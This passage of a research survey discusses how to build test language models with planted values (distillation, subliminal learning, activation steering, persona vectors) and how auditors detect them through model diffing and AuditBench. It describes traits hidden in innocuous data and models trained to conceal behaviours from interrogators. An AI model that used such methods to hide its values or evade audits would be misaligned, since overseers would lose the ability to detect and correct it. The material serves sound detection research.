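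On-policy training also did less harm to the student's other abilities. When a 3-billion-parameter student learned the safety prompt, its medical accuracy stayed about four points higher than when it trained on the teacher's text. The teacher has to stay fixed, though. On the medical task, a student reached 56.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.0% with a teacher that changed along with it.

*OSPD* (2026) uses a related approach for fictional characters, with a teacher that updates slowly. The teacher sees a profile of about 2,000 tokens, while the student sees a summary of about 100 tokens. The student still needs that summary when in use, so the method would have to change for a test model that must show its value without a prompt.

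### Planting a weaker or stronger value

Testing how small a change a detector can find takes copies at several strengths. Rewording the prompt ("care slightly about animals") is an unreliable way to get them. *DIAL* (2026) instead defines the teacher at an adherence level $\alpha$ by combining the model's probabilities with and without the instruction:

$$p_\alpha(v) \propto p_{\text{base}}(v)^{\,1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{prompted}}(v)^{\,\alpha}.$$

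This gives the unprompted model at $\alpha = 0$ and the prompted model at $\alpha = 1$. With two options, the log-odds change linearly with $\alpha$. In the supplier example, the probability of "free-range" is 0.30 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.57 at 0.5, 0.80 at 1 and 0.97 at 2.

The system trains an adapter to reproduce these teachers at levels from 0.5 to 2. The adapter takes the instruction and the level and edits the activations at one layer of a frozen model. On Gemma-2-9B, scores for how clearly the answers showed a requested concept, such as Shakespearean style, rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42 out of 2. Scores for personas the adapter had never trained on rose from 12 out of 100 with no instruction to 76 at $\alpha = 1$ and 91 at $\alpha = 2$.

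The prompt alone scored 92.5 on those personas, so the adapter at a nominal level of 1 fell well short of the prompt it was imitating. The experimenter sets the level but still has to measure the resulting strength. High levels can also make answers less coherent.

All of this concerns styles, personas and checkable instructions such as output format. Nobody knows whether the same control works on a value conflict. Increasing $\alpha$ might raise the price that the copy will recommend paying for free-range eggs, or it might only make the copy mention hens more often.

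The adapter edits the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged, so the result is close to activation steering. A researcher who needs the change in the weights could use the same graded teachers to train a separate LoRA student at each level. Two other options would take less compute. *Prompt Baking* (2024) suggests stopping the distillation early. With an "always sad" prompt, negative sentiment rose gradually during training from the unprompted level to the prompted one. Wang and colleagues multiply a finished adapter by a factor $q$ between 0 and 1, which moves the weights part of the way back to the parent. They did this to repair side effects, but varying $q$ would also produce a graded series of copies from one training run.

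### A fuller recipe for a character

A single paragraph of instructions leaves much of an assistant's character unspecified. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. The "loving" persona has a deep love for all living beings, which makes it similar to the animal-welfare copy. Others are sarcastic, poetic or deliberately malicious.

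The first stage is distillation through DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the student answers the same questions without the constitution. The larger model's answers are used as the preferred responses and the student's as the rejected ones. Many of the questions relate to the constitution, which greatly reduced the amount of data needed.

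In the second stage, the distilled student generates 10,000 answers to requests for self-reflection, such as a long encyclopaedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. Supervised training on these transcripts is meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution left out.

To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which. A judge then inferred the choice from the model's answer. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The rankings of the three parent models correlated at 0.44 on average before training and at 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

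That is good evidence that the change was large, but also that it was broad. The training shifted many traits and suppressed opposite traits that were not in the constitution. Someone who wants to change a single value would have to write a much narrower constitution and still run the tests for side effects.

The trained personas were hard to dislodge. In one test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer, and the altered copy then responded to "Tell me more". A classifier tried to name the persona from that second response, where 1 is a perfect score. Copies that had only been distilled scored 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the original model, and copies that had also trained on their own reflections scored 0.86 to 0.95. Prompted models often returned to the usual assistant manner when told to stop role-playing. Because a classifier can recognise a persona by its tone, the scores are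 better evidence of a copy's manner than of how it would settle a conflict between values.

The recipe's preferred and rejected answers come from different models, so a test model trained this way also learns to write like GLM. A control copy could be trained with preferred answers that GLM wrote without the constitution in its prompt. The second stage also gives the test model a lot of practice at describing itself, so an auditor might discover the planted value by asking about it.

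The models mostly kept their general abilities, although the loving copy of Qwen 2.5 7B dropped from 54.7% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### What the student learns from its teacher

The student is trained on the teacher's answers, without the instruction that produced them. If the teacher responds to "give weight to animal suffering" by recommending vegan menus, the student learns to recommend them too. Researchers should therefore describe the planted value from the teacher's answers as well as from the prompt.

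Prompted models also tend to overact. When Maiya and colleagues had a judge compare answers for coherence, their fully trained copies beat prompted models in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. They also beat the copies that had only been distilled, in 75% to 88% of comparisons, which suggests that distillation passes on some of the exaggeration. (The judge was the same GLM model that had served as the teacher, so it may have favoured answers like its own.)

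A teacher told to care about animals may also mention them when answering a question about tax, and a student trained on its unfiltered answers will learn to do the same. The simplest remedy is to omit the system prompt for questions unrelated to the value and train the student on the parent model's answers to them. Selecting among students also keeps this leakage fairly low. In the study by Szablewski and colleagues, no distilled student showed its habit in more than 3.2% of unrelated answers, far below the rate for the worst prompted model.

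### Preferences hidden in numbers

A filter can remove the exaggerations and lapses it can recognise, but it may not remove everything the teacher passes on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't in a strict numerical format, then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists. This substantially increased its preference for owls. Students trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher served as a control.

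The same thing happened with other animals, with trees, and with teachers trained to be misaligned. The traits also passed to the student through code and written reasoning. Cloud and colleagues couldn't reliably spot the hidden trait by reading examples of the data, and neither could the language models they asked to look for it.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

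Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both started from the same weights. A linear approximation shows the idea. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \Delta$ and the student's $\theta_0$, and let $J$ describe how the outputs on some input change with the weights. The outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. A gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

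$$\Delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta \, \|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0,$$

whatever the input was. With a different starting point, the weights don't line up and the argument fails.

The argument applies to teachers whose weights have changed, but a prompted teacher has the same weights as its parent, so the transfer of its value to the student needs another explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own.

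The teacher's vector was estimated as the average difference between its activations with the owl-style prompt and with a neutral one. During training on filtered numbers, the student's activations shifted steadily in that direction. In a student trained on neutral numbers, alignment with the vector stayed near 0.1. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. After training, resetting the student's activations along the learned direction to their levels in the parent model removed more than half of the new preference.

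This would explain why the effect depends on the base model. A vector for "cat" makes a model talk about cats, but it also shifts the model's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but not the shifts in number choice, and a student with the same internal directions can reduce its loss by learning the vector. It would also explain why some traits don't transfer. Of 16 animals tested on Qwen2.5-7B, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that produced no preference when added directly, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

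The vector doesn't account for the whole effect, and transfer was much weaker in Gemma than in Qwen. In three models, transfer appeared when the student was trained with LoRA adapters and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's update separately, but not when all the weights were trained. Most test models are trained with LoRA, so the conditions that favour transfer are common.

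An informal experiment suggests that not everything in a prompt transfers this way. The experimenter put eight long random passwords in a system prompt and distilled it into Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, training them to match the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary instructions and answers. The students became no more likely to produce the passwords. In a follow-up with much shorter contents, prompts of the form "you like ..." transferred far better than prompts of the form "password = ...". A random password presumably has little effect on how a model answers other questions, so the answers contain almost no information about it. The experimenter didn't test different base models, so some of the transfer in the follow-up may have been ordinary distillation.

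A value is much more like a liking for owls than a password, because it changes many answers slightly. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) points to evidence that hidden traits become easier to recover as the number of independent examples grows, so a large distillation set is more likely to carry them than a small one.

### What to filter, and which model to train

If the teacher and student share a base model, the control data should come from a teacher that never had the value in its prompt. A control copy trained on the prompted teacher's data might still acquire some of the value, even after every answer about animals is deleted. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) applies the same principle to teachers trained on synthetic documents to love an animal. Its controls use a "placebo" teacher, trained from the same base model on documents that don't mention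 animals.

Unwanted traits can pass to the student in the same way. Suppose the system prompt also makes the teacher more willing to overrule clients. Even if a researcher dropped every answer in which it does so, the student might still become a little more inclined to do it. Inspecting the data can't rule this out, so the researcher has to test the trained student. Comparing the student with its parent model can also reveal traits that aren't visible in the training data. When *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the output scores of a cat-loving student with those of its parent, words such as "kitten" and "furry" stood out, although the student had trained only on numbers.

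Using a student from another model family avoids most of the hidden transfer, which is why Szablewski and colleagues used different base models for their teachers and students. Filtering then controls much more of what the student learns. But the student also picks up the teacher's writing style, and matching probabilities becomes awkward because the two models divide text into different tokens. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* computes the loss for such pairs only over the tokens that both models share.

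Hidden transfer of the target value does no harm in the animal-welfare copy, because the copy is meant to acquire that value anyway. A teacher and student with the same parent would be the natural choice there, with a second student distilled from the unprompted parent as the control. A teacher from another family makes more sense when the experiment depends on knowing exactly which text taught the value, for example when testing whether an auditor can trace the change back to the training data.

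## Steering activations while the model runs

Blank and colleagues' explanation of hidden transfer suggests that a system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations. Activation steering adds such a vector directly, without a prompt or training. The test model is then the parent model plus a few lines of code that edit its activations as it generates text.

### Making a steering vector

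Researchers begin with questions that each have two answers, one that follows the value and one that goes against it. For animal welfare, a caterer could ask which egg supplier to use. One answer recommends the free-range eggs despite their price, and the other recommends the caged eggs because they cost less. The parent model processes every answer, and the researchers record the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are these averages for the two answers to question $i$, the steering vector is

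$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{-}.$$

Subtracting removes whatever the two sets of answers share, such as the subject of eggs, but keeps every consistent difference, including unwanted ones. If the free-range answers are longer or warmer, the vector will also push the model towards longer or warmer answers. If the opposing answers show contempt for hens instead of citing the lower price, the vector may represent the contrast between kindness and cruelty more than the contrast between welfare and cost.

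Steering doesn't take much data. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with 200 examples for each. For one of these, a vegan persona, vectors made from few examples worked best at low coefficients. With more examples, the coefficient could go higher before the answers deteriorated.

Another way to find the direction is to use the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two kinds of answer, as *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* does. This gives nearly the same direction as subtracting means. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, sampled several answers to each request instead of writing pairs, had a judge score which of two values each answer favoured, and fitted the direction in which the activations changed with the score. They compared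 only answers to the same request, so differences in subject couldn't affect the result.

### Persona vectors

The pipeline in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates the first method. Given the name of a character trait and a short description, it writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The trait's vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of answers. The researchers mainly studied evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up, in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. To test whether the vectors cause these traits, they added each one to the model's activations as it ran. The "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user.

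They also compared these vectors with the effects of fine-tuning. Some of their training sets produced bad traits as a side effect. One contained only mistaken answers to maths problems, and the models trained on it showed all three traits. Subtracting the matching vector after training reversed the change but made the models less capable. Adding the vector during training kept the trait from developing, with little or no loss of capability. The vector already supplied the shift that would have helped the model fit the data, so training built less of that shift into the weights.

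How strongly a dataset activated a persona vector also predicted which trait training on it would produce. Liu and colleagues used similar vectors to predict how training on one value spreads to others. These results suggest that fine-tuning moves a model along roughly the same directions that steering uses. They are the best evidence that a steered model can stand in for one whose values changed in training. But most of the traits were character flaws, and a direction that accounts for much of a change may not account for all of it.

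### Layer, tokens and dose

Researchers then add $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at one layer while the model generates text. One way to choose the layer is to find where the activations for the two kinds of answer are furthest apart. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) combined this measure with the accuracy of a linear probe and chose layer 15 of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. But separation may be a poor guide, since it had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how well steering worked across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours. They compared behaviours at a single layer, so this doesn't rule out using separation to compare layers, but it is safer to steer at each layer in turn and score the generated text. In a sweep of this kind on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, steering for honesty worked best around layer 26 and steering for compassion around layer 29. Just past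 layer 30, strong steering for compassion badly damaged the text.

Researchers can steer activations only on the tokens that the model writes, or on the prompt tokens as well. Steering the prompt may change how the model interprets the question, for example its assessment of how bad the cages are, as well as how it weighs that against the price. Che and Wu steered both the prompt and the model's output.

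Coefficients from different papers aren't comparable, because the vectors have different lengths. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, settled on a coefficient of 1, while Abootorabi and colleagues got the best accuracy with coefficients between 15 and 20. It helps to scale the vector so that $\alpha = 1$ moves the activations by the average distance between opposing and supporting answers.

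The coefficient $\alpha$ then sets the size of the change. Suppose the log-odds of recommending free-range eggs change in proportion to $\alpha$, as with the graded teachers in *DIAL*. If the parent recommends them in 30 of 100 conflicts and $\alpha = 1$ raises this to 60, then $\alpha = 0.5$ would give about 44, $\alpha = 2$ about 84, and $\alpha = -1$ about 11. A single vector would therefore provide a series of test models, including some that give hen welfare less weight than the parent does.

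Real models follow such a curve only over a limited range, because the layers after the edit aren't linear. In Bas and Novak's tests, most behaviours became stronger as the coefficient rose to a low or moderate value, then weakened as it rose further, while coherence fell throughout. The tester therefore has to measure the expression rate at every coefficient used.

Adding a vector isn't the only way to steer. Che and Wu instead fixed how far the activations lay along a direction $u$ of length 1:

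$$h' = h + (\alpha - u^\top h)\,u.$$

Suppose two prompts start at 2 and 6 along this direction. Adding 3 moves them to 5 and 9, keeping the gap between them, while fixing the level at 9 moves both to 9. If the model uses this direction to represent how much is at stake for the hens, fixing the level would erase the difference between a mild case and a severe one. Adding therefore seems better for a planted value that should still respond to circumstances.

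### Steering one value against another

Che and Wu directly tested steering on value conflicts. In one request, a user asks how to knock down a wasp nest above the front door that night, which sets harmlessness against helpfulness. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value, and the difference between the two scores is the *margin*. They steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 12, once in each direction, and reported how much the margin changed between the two.

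Che and Wu composed steering directions for a pair of values from other pairs, without any labels for the pair they were steering. They found one axis shared by the other pairs and gave each value $i$ a number $\lambda_i$ on it. To favour value $i$ over value $j$, they pushed along that axis in the direction given by the sign of $\lambda_i - \lambda_j$. Over eight pairs, the composed directions produced an average swing of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions.

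A shared axis is convenient for anyone who lacks examples of a particular conflict, but it makes planting a single value harder. If one axis works for nearly every pair, steering towards privacy over autonomy is almost the same as steering towards honesty over helpfulness. Che and Wu also tried each pair's fitted direction on the nine other pairs in a set of ten, and 86% of these 90 combinations produced a swing of more than 10 points. Many of the pairs set a protective value against helpfulness or autonomy, so the axis may amount to general caution about doing what the user asks. An animal-welfare vector could contain much of the same caution, in which case the copy would side with the hens but might also refuse to help with the wasp nest.

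The effect also varied widely between pairs of values. In the run on ten pairs, the swing was 85.7 points for privacy over autonomy and only 14.9 for honesty over wellbeing. All of these results come from one layer of one model. Che and Wu chose the settings partly by using the evaluation requests, and they give no error margins for the swings.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether steering vectors reflect the known relations between human values. They used 20 values from an extended version of Schwartz's circle, spaced 18 degrees apart. If the vectors matched the theory, the similarity between two values $k$ steps apart would be $\cos(18^\circ k)$, which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. They made a vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 from each, and compared the resulting similarities with these predictions.

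Vectors made by subtracting means followed the theory to some extent, with a rank correlation of 0.46 in a Qwen model that had only had pretraining. A variant that first breaks activations into more interpretable features reached 0.51. Vectors optimised directly to make the wanted answers likelier showed no reliable relation to the theory. On that model they raised the choice of value-aligned answers about as much as some of the other methods did, so success on the target value gives little information about what else will move. (On Llama 3.1 8B they were also much weaker, at 6 to 8 points against nearly 18 for subtracting means.)

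The relations carried over to behaviour. Steering with the mean-difference vectors tended to raise the values next to the target and lower those opposite it, while the optimised vectors changed other values less predictably. The spread from the mean-difference vectors is more orderly than a general shift towards caution, and it might make a test model more realistic, since people who care more about nature also tend to care less about power. But most test models start from models already trained as assistants, and in the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model, the correlation for the mean-difference vectors was only 0.24.

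### Steering compared with training

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared steering against LoRA adapters trained with DPO, using matching data. They wrote 1,501 requests for advice that involve conflicting values, and took 152 varied value profiles from a survey of Americans. For each request, they picked the two relevant values that mattered most to the person and tried to make Llama 3.1 8B favour them. They built a steering vector and an adapter for each value, both from about 137 contrasting pairs of answers. The table shows the rank correlation between the person's values and those in the model's advice, and a judge's score from 1 to 5 for the logic of the advice.

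| Method | Match with the person's values | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| DPO | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Prompt naming the values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering and prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| DPO and prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Steering came close to DPO in strength but did more damage to the reasoning. The prompt did about as well as DPO with the least damage of the three. The judge probably scored the altered models too low, because human raters gave the combination of DPO and prompt 3.88 and the judge gave it 3.41. The human raters didn't score any steered answers, so how much damage steering did in this study is uncertain.

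Every method worked least well on self-enhancement, the group of values that includes power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's helpful and cautious defaults. Bhatia and colleagues had similar difficulty using DPO training on stances that a model seldom took.

Their method also selected new vectors for each request and applied none when no values were relevant. A test model with one planted value would instead get the same steering whatever the user asked about.

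### Long conversations

Most tests of steering use a single question and answer, but Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, ran ten-turn conversations. A second model played the user and pushed towards either the same value as the steering or the opposite one. The researchers tested three assistants on two value conflicts, self-direction against security and universalism against power, and tracked the assistant's values with a linear probe on its activations.

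When the user disagreed with the assistant's instructions or steering, the assistant usually sided with whichever matched its original leaning (39 of 48 cases). It made little difference whether that was the user or the steering. A tester who plants concern for hens in a model that already leans that way might therefore overestimate how firmly the steering keeps that value in place.

Steering held up better than a system prompt when the researchers pushed a model against the values it tended towards. In one set of conversations, Llama 3.1 8B had instructions to favour power, and the user favoured it too. By the seventh turn, the prompted model had drifted back to universalism, while the steered model showed no lasting reversal and its text stayed fairly coherent.

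In other cases, steering made the text incoherent. When the researchers steered Qwen3-14B towards security with a user who wanted the same, coherence fell to 25.0 out of 100, compared with 83.5 for the unsteered model. The answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Steering the same model towards self-direction left it fluent, with a score of 87.7. A softer version, which pushes less when the activations already point the right way, raised coherence under security steering to only 46.3. Both Llama models became incoherent when steered towards universalism, but Qwen did not.

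Liscio and colleagues used a single coefficient for each model, so a smaller one might have avoided some of these collapses. Their probe was trained on separate pieces of text, and nobody checked its readings of conversations against human judgement. Still, a tester who steers at several strengths in both directions can't assume that $-\alpha$ is as safe as $+\alpha$.

One remedy is to steer only the tokens that need it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes two methods that check each token's position along the steering direction. If a token is on the wrong side of a boundary, one method moves it to a set target and the other reflects it across the boundary. Both leave other tokens unchanged. In long conversations, these methods caused far less repetition than a constant push. They were developed to restore honesty and compassion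 in models given malicious instructions, where most tokens start on the wrong side. If a parent model already shows moderate concern for animals, its tokens might already be on the right side, and the steering would then do nothing.

### Strength against coherence

Bas and Novak's study has the starkest figures on how steering affects the text. A judge gave the steered answers 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. The steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The steered model often talked about the planted behaviour instead of answering the user's question.

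These averages cover all trials, and Bas and Novak don't give the coefficients behind them, so the averages may partly reflect stronger steering than anyone would choose. Steered answers can stay coherent. In Che and Wu's tests, answers scored about 84 for coherence with directions fitted to the pair, and 88 with random directions.

The damage also depends on the target. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 for showing the behaviour, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model (Bas and Novak). On public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge that a role requires. Steering also scored lower than prompting, 67.1 against 88.7, on a group of recognisable personas that included vegans, even though a value seems more like a disposition than knowledge.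 If a copy has to know which farming practices hurt hens, a vector may not supply that knowledge.

In a broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts and 15 measures that included knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. It tested each adjustable method at different strengths. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written by another model without also causing more side effects overall.

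The next table gives some of their results for the smaller model, each at the steering strength that best balanced concept, relevance and fluency. All three measures run from 0 to 2. The gated vector is a learned method that steers the model at every layer and varies its strength from token to token.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
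| LoRA adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gated vector | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The simple difference of means, the usual way to steer a test model, expressed the concept less than a third as strongly as the LoRA adapter and reduced fluency much more. The gated vector was the strongest method in the table, but it requires training, which removes part of the appeal of steering.

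The side effects also grew on unfamiliar prompts. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering with the difference of means induced the concept about as strongly as before, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A coefficient tuned on short questions about catering may therefore be too strong for an auditor's prompts.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains, which suggests that the model represents the concepts together and isn't just responding to a disturbance. The concepts were topics and styles rather than values, but Che and Wu's shared axis suggests the same problem for values.

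Poor coherence is a problem when testing detectors because an auditor could notice the odd text without noticing the value. A random vector of the same length could serve as a control, but it usually damages the text less. A better control would be a vector for an unrelated value, tuned until the model's answers are about as coherent as those of the animal-welfare copy.

### Whether the model can notice

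A steered model might also report to the auditor that something is wrong. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) tested this by adding vectors for concepts such as London and asking models whether they detected an injected thought. Without special training, none of the seven models reported the injection more than 8.1% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 500 concepts. Some training examples had a vector for the concept, some had a prompt that suggested the wrong concept, and others had random noise or no injection. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models reported an injection when there wasn't one.

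Detection depended on both strength and direction. In a simple statistical model, how easily a push stands out is

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. A push stands out when it is large compared with the usual variation in its direction. Gemma 2 9B detected almost nothing below $\alpha = 1$ and more than 90% of injections by $\alpha = 2$. But the trained models mostly missed vectors of the same length that pointed in unfamiliar directions, so they had learned to recognise a certain family of vectors and not tampering in general.

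Noticing the steering didn't help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained version of Gemma gave the wrong answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the original. This was partly because strong steering made some original models produce gibberish, while the trained ones stayed fluent enough to state the wrong answer.

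These experiments added concept vectors at a single token, so nobody knows how well a model would notice a value added throughout a conversation. Ordinary parent models will probably notice very little. A tester can check by asking the steered copy and the parent whether anything is interfering with their thoughts. If only the copy reports interference, an auditor could identify it from that report, which a successor with trained values wouldn't give.

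### A stand-in for a changed successor

Steering has advantages over training a copy. It needs a few hundred answers and no training run, so a researcher can plant dozens of values in an afternoon. Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the parent exactly, which makes the null test easy. Steering at a series of doses also avoids the random differences between training runs that made Szablewski and colleagues' copies vary.

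A successor's values would be in its weights, but steering changes only a model's activations. A detector that compares weights would therefore find no change in a steered model. Otherwise, the difference is partly a matter of where the change is stored. Adding the same vector to every token's activations at one layer has the same effect as adding a constant term, or bias, to that layer's output, and a researcher could store that term with the other weights. The resulting model would still be unusual, because ordinary training changes many weights at once.

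A more serious problem is that the push is constant. At the steered layer, the activations differ from the parent's by exactly $\alpha v$ on every token the tester steers, whether or not the text involves the value. A natural change of values might show up mainly where the value is relevant. A detector that compares activations could find the steered change on any text, and it would be recovering the vector that the tester added.

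Trained test models have a milder form of the same fault. Cloud and Slocum found traces of planted facts on unrelated text, and Blank and colleagues found that students of prompted teachers learn something close to a fixed vector. So a steered model may approximate a narrowly trained copy reasonably well, while both differ from a successor that changed during a long and varied training run. The persona-vector results make it plausible that a steered model resembles such a successor more closely, but only in the direction of the change. They don't show that ordinary training applies the change evenly to every token.

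A steered copy also lacks whatever else training would have taught it. A model trained on documents about its concern for animals can describe that concern and give reasons for it. A steered model may choose free-range eggs but explain the choice badly, or deny having any special concern for hens, so an auditor who relies on interviews would face a different task with each model.

Most of these objections matter less for detectors that only read answers, such as a set of value-conflict prompts whose answers are scored by a judge. These detectors never see the activations, and the tester can keep the steering weak enough for the text to remain normal. It is still worth repeating the test at one or two steering strengths, each time comparing the steered model with a copy trained to express the new values at the same rate. If the detector scores much better on the steered model, it is probably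 responding to something about the steering.

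## How easily each method's change can be found at equal strength

Like steering, training can leave marks in a model's activations even on text unrelated to the planted value. If an ordinary change of values wouldn't leave these marks, a detector that relies on them will do well on test models but miss the ordinary change.

One way to look for marks left by a training method is to plant the same change by several methods at the same strength, measured by expression rate. If a detector then finds the change far more often in one copy than in another, something other than the expression rate must explain the difference. It may be a mark of the training method or a difference in behaviour that the rate doesn't capture. Nobody has measured how visible a natural shift of values would be, so the copy in which the change is harder to detect isn't necessarily the more realistic one.

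### Traces in unrelated text

Cloud and Slocum reported that planted facts can show up in a model's activations before anyone asks about them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this systematically with *model diffing*, which means comparing a model's internal activations with those of its parent. They ran both models on $N = 10{,}000$ samples of ordinary pretraining text and averaged the difference at the middle layer for each of the first five token positions $j$:

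$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{copy}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{parent}}_{i,j}\right).$$

The researchers interpreted this average vector in two ways. They used a tool called *Patchscope* to insert it into a short prompt and record which words the model then predicted. They also added a scaled-up version of it to the copy's activations while the copy answered everyday requests, which exaggerated whatever the training had added.

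Both readings revealed the training topic. When the researchers steered a copy trained on the false cake facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about cake-baking methods. A copy trained only on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats wrote about "cozy cat coffee". Between 20% and 80% of the top twenty Patchscope words at the best position concerned the training topic, depending on the model and the type of training.

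The study covered 33 fine-tuned copies of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents about false facts, and most of the others on harmful advice or a word-guessing game. GPT-5 acted as an auditor. Given the decoded words, the steered answers and five questions to put to both models, it identified the broad subject of training for 91% of the copies. With the same words and answers but no questions, it identified the subject for 82%. An auditor that could only chat did so for 39%, with fifty questions.

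When Minder and colleagues applied the method to ordinary, broad chat training, they found little or no trace. The auditor did about as well as before when they compared some of the document-trained copies with the original pretrained models, even though the difference then included everything that had turned the model into an assistant as well as the planted facts. The last, narrow stage of training evidently dominated the activations, and it's hard to see why a gradual shift of values during broad training would do the same.

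The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes at every token. To test this, the researchers reset the copy's activations along the direction of the average difference to the parent's level, and left everything else alone. With $u$ as that direction scaled to length 1, this is

$$\tilde{h} = h^{\text{copy}} + \left(u^\top (h^{\text{parent}} - h^{\text{copy}})\right)u.$$

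In all three models tested, the copies then predicted their training documents less well. Two of them predicted ordinary web text better, so the lean towards the topic had been making those predictions worse. The third, Gemma 3 1B, predicted web text slightly less well, but resetting other directions had about the same effect.

If overfitting causes the traces, making the training data more varied should weaken them. Minder and colleagues added up to 80,000 samples of web text to 40,000 synthetic documents. One web sample for every ten documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, the auditor's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the topic but none of the specific facts. But belief in the planted facts also fell, most sharply in Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces may have weakened partly because the planted change was weaker.

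A detector applied to the animal-welfare copy could decode words such as "eggs" and "supplier" and be wrongly counted as having found a value. The control copy trained on the same purchasing questions guards against this, because it should produce those words too.

### Documents and transcripts in AuditBench

Minder and colleagues needed the parent model for their comparison, but Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditors that had only the altered model. Their benchmark, AuditBench (February 2026), has 14 hidden behaviours, including constant flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and the concern for animals described earlier. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by two methods.

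The first method used 40,000 documents per behaviour, which described fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. The second used 6,000 transcripts, half of them demonstrations from a prompted teacher and half ordinary conversations. A further round of training taught every model to hide its behaviour, using conversations in which an automated interrogator had extracted an admission and another model had rewritten the answer to remove it. One version of this training was ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten answers. The other used KTO, a preference method that learns from unpaired good and bad examples, so the original admissions could serve as bad examples. Both versions included demonstrations of the behaviour so that the model would keep it. Planting each behaviour in two ways and hiding it in two ways produced 56 models.

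Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios per model and measured strength as the share in which a judge rated the behaviour at least 5 on a ten-point scale. Every altered model showed its behaviour more often than the unaltered Llama did. But they didn't tune the two methods to the same strength, so differences in how easily auditors found the behaviours may partly reflect differences in their strength.

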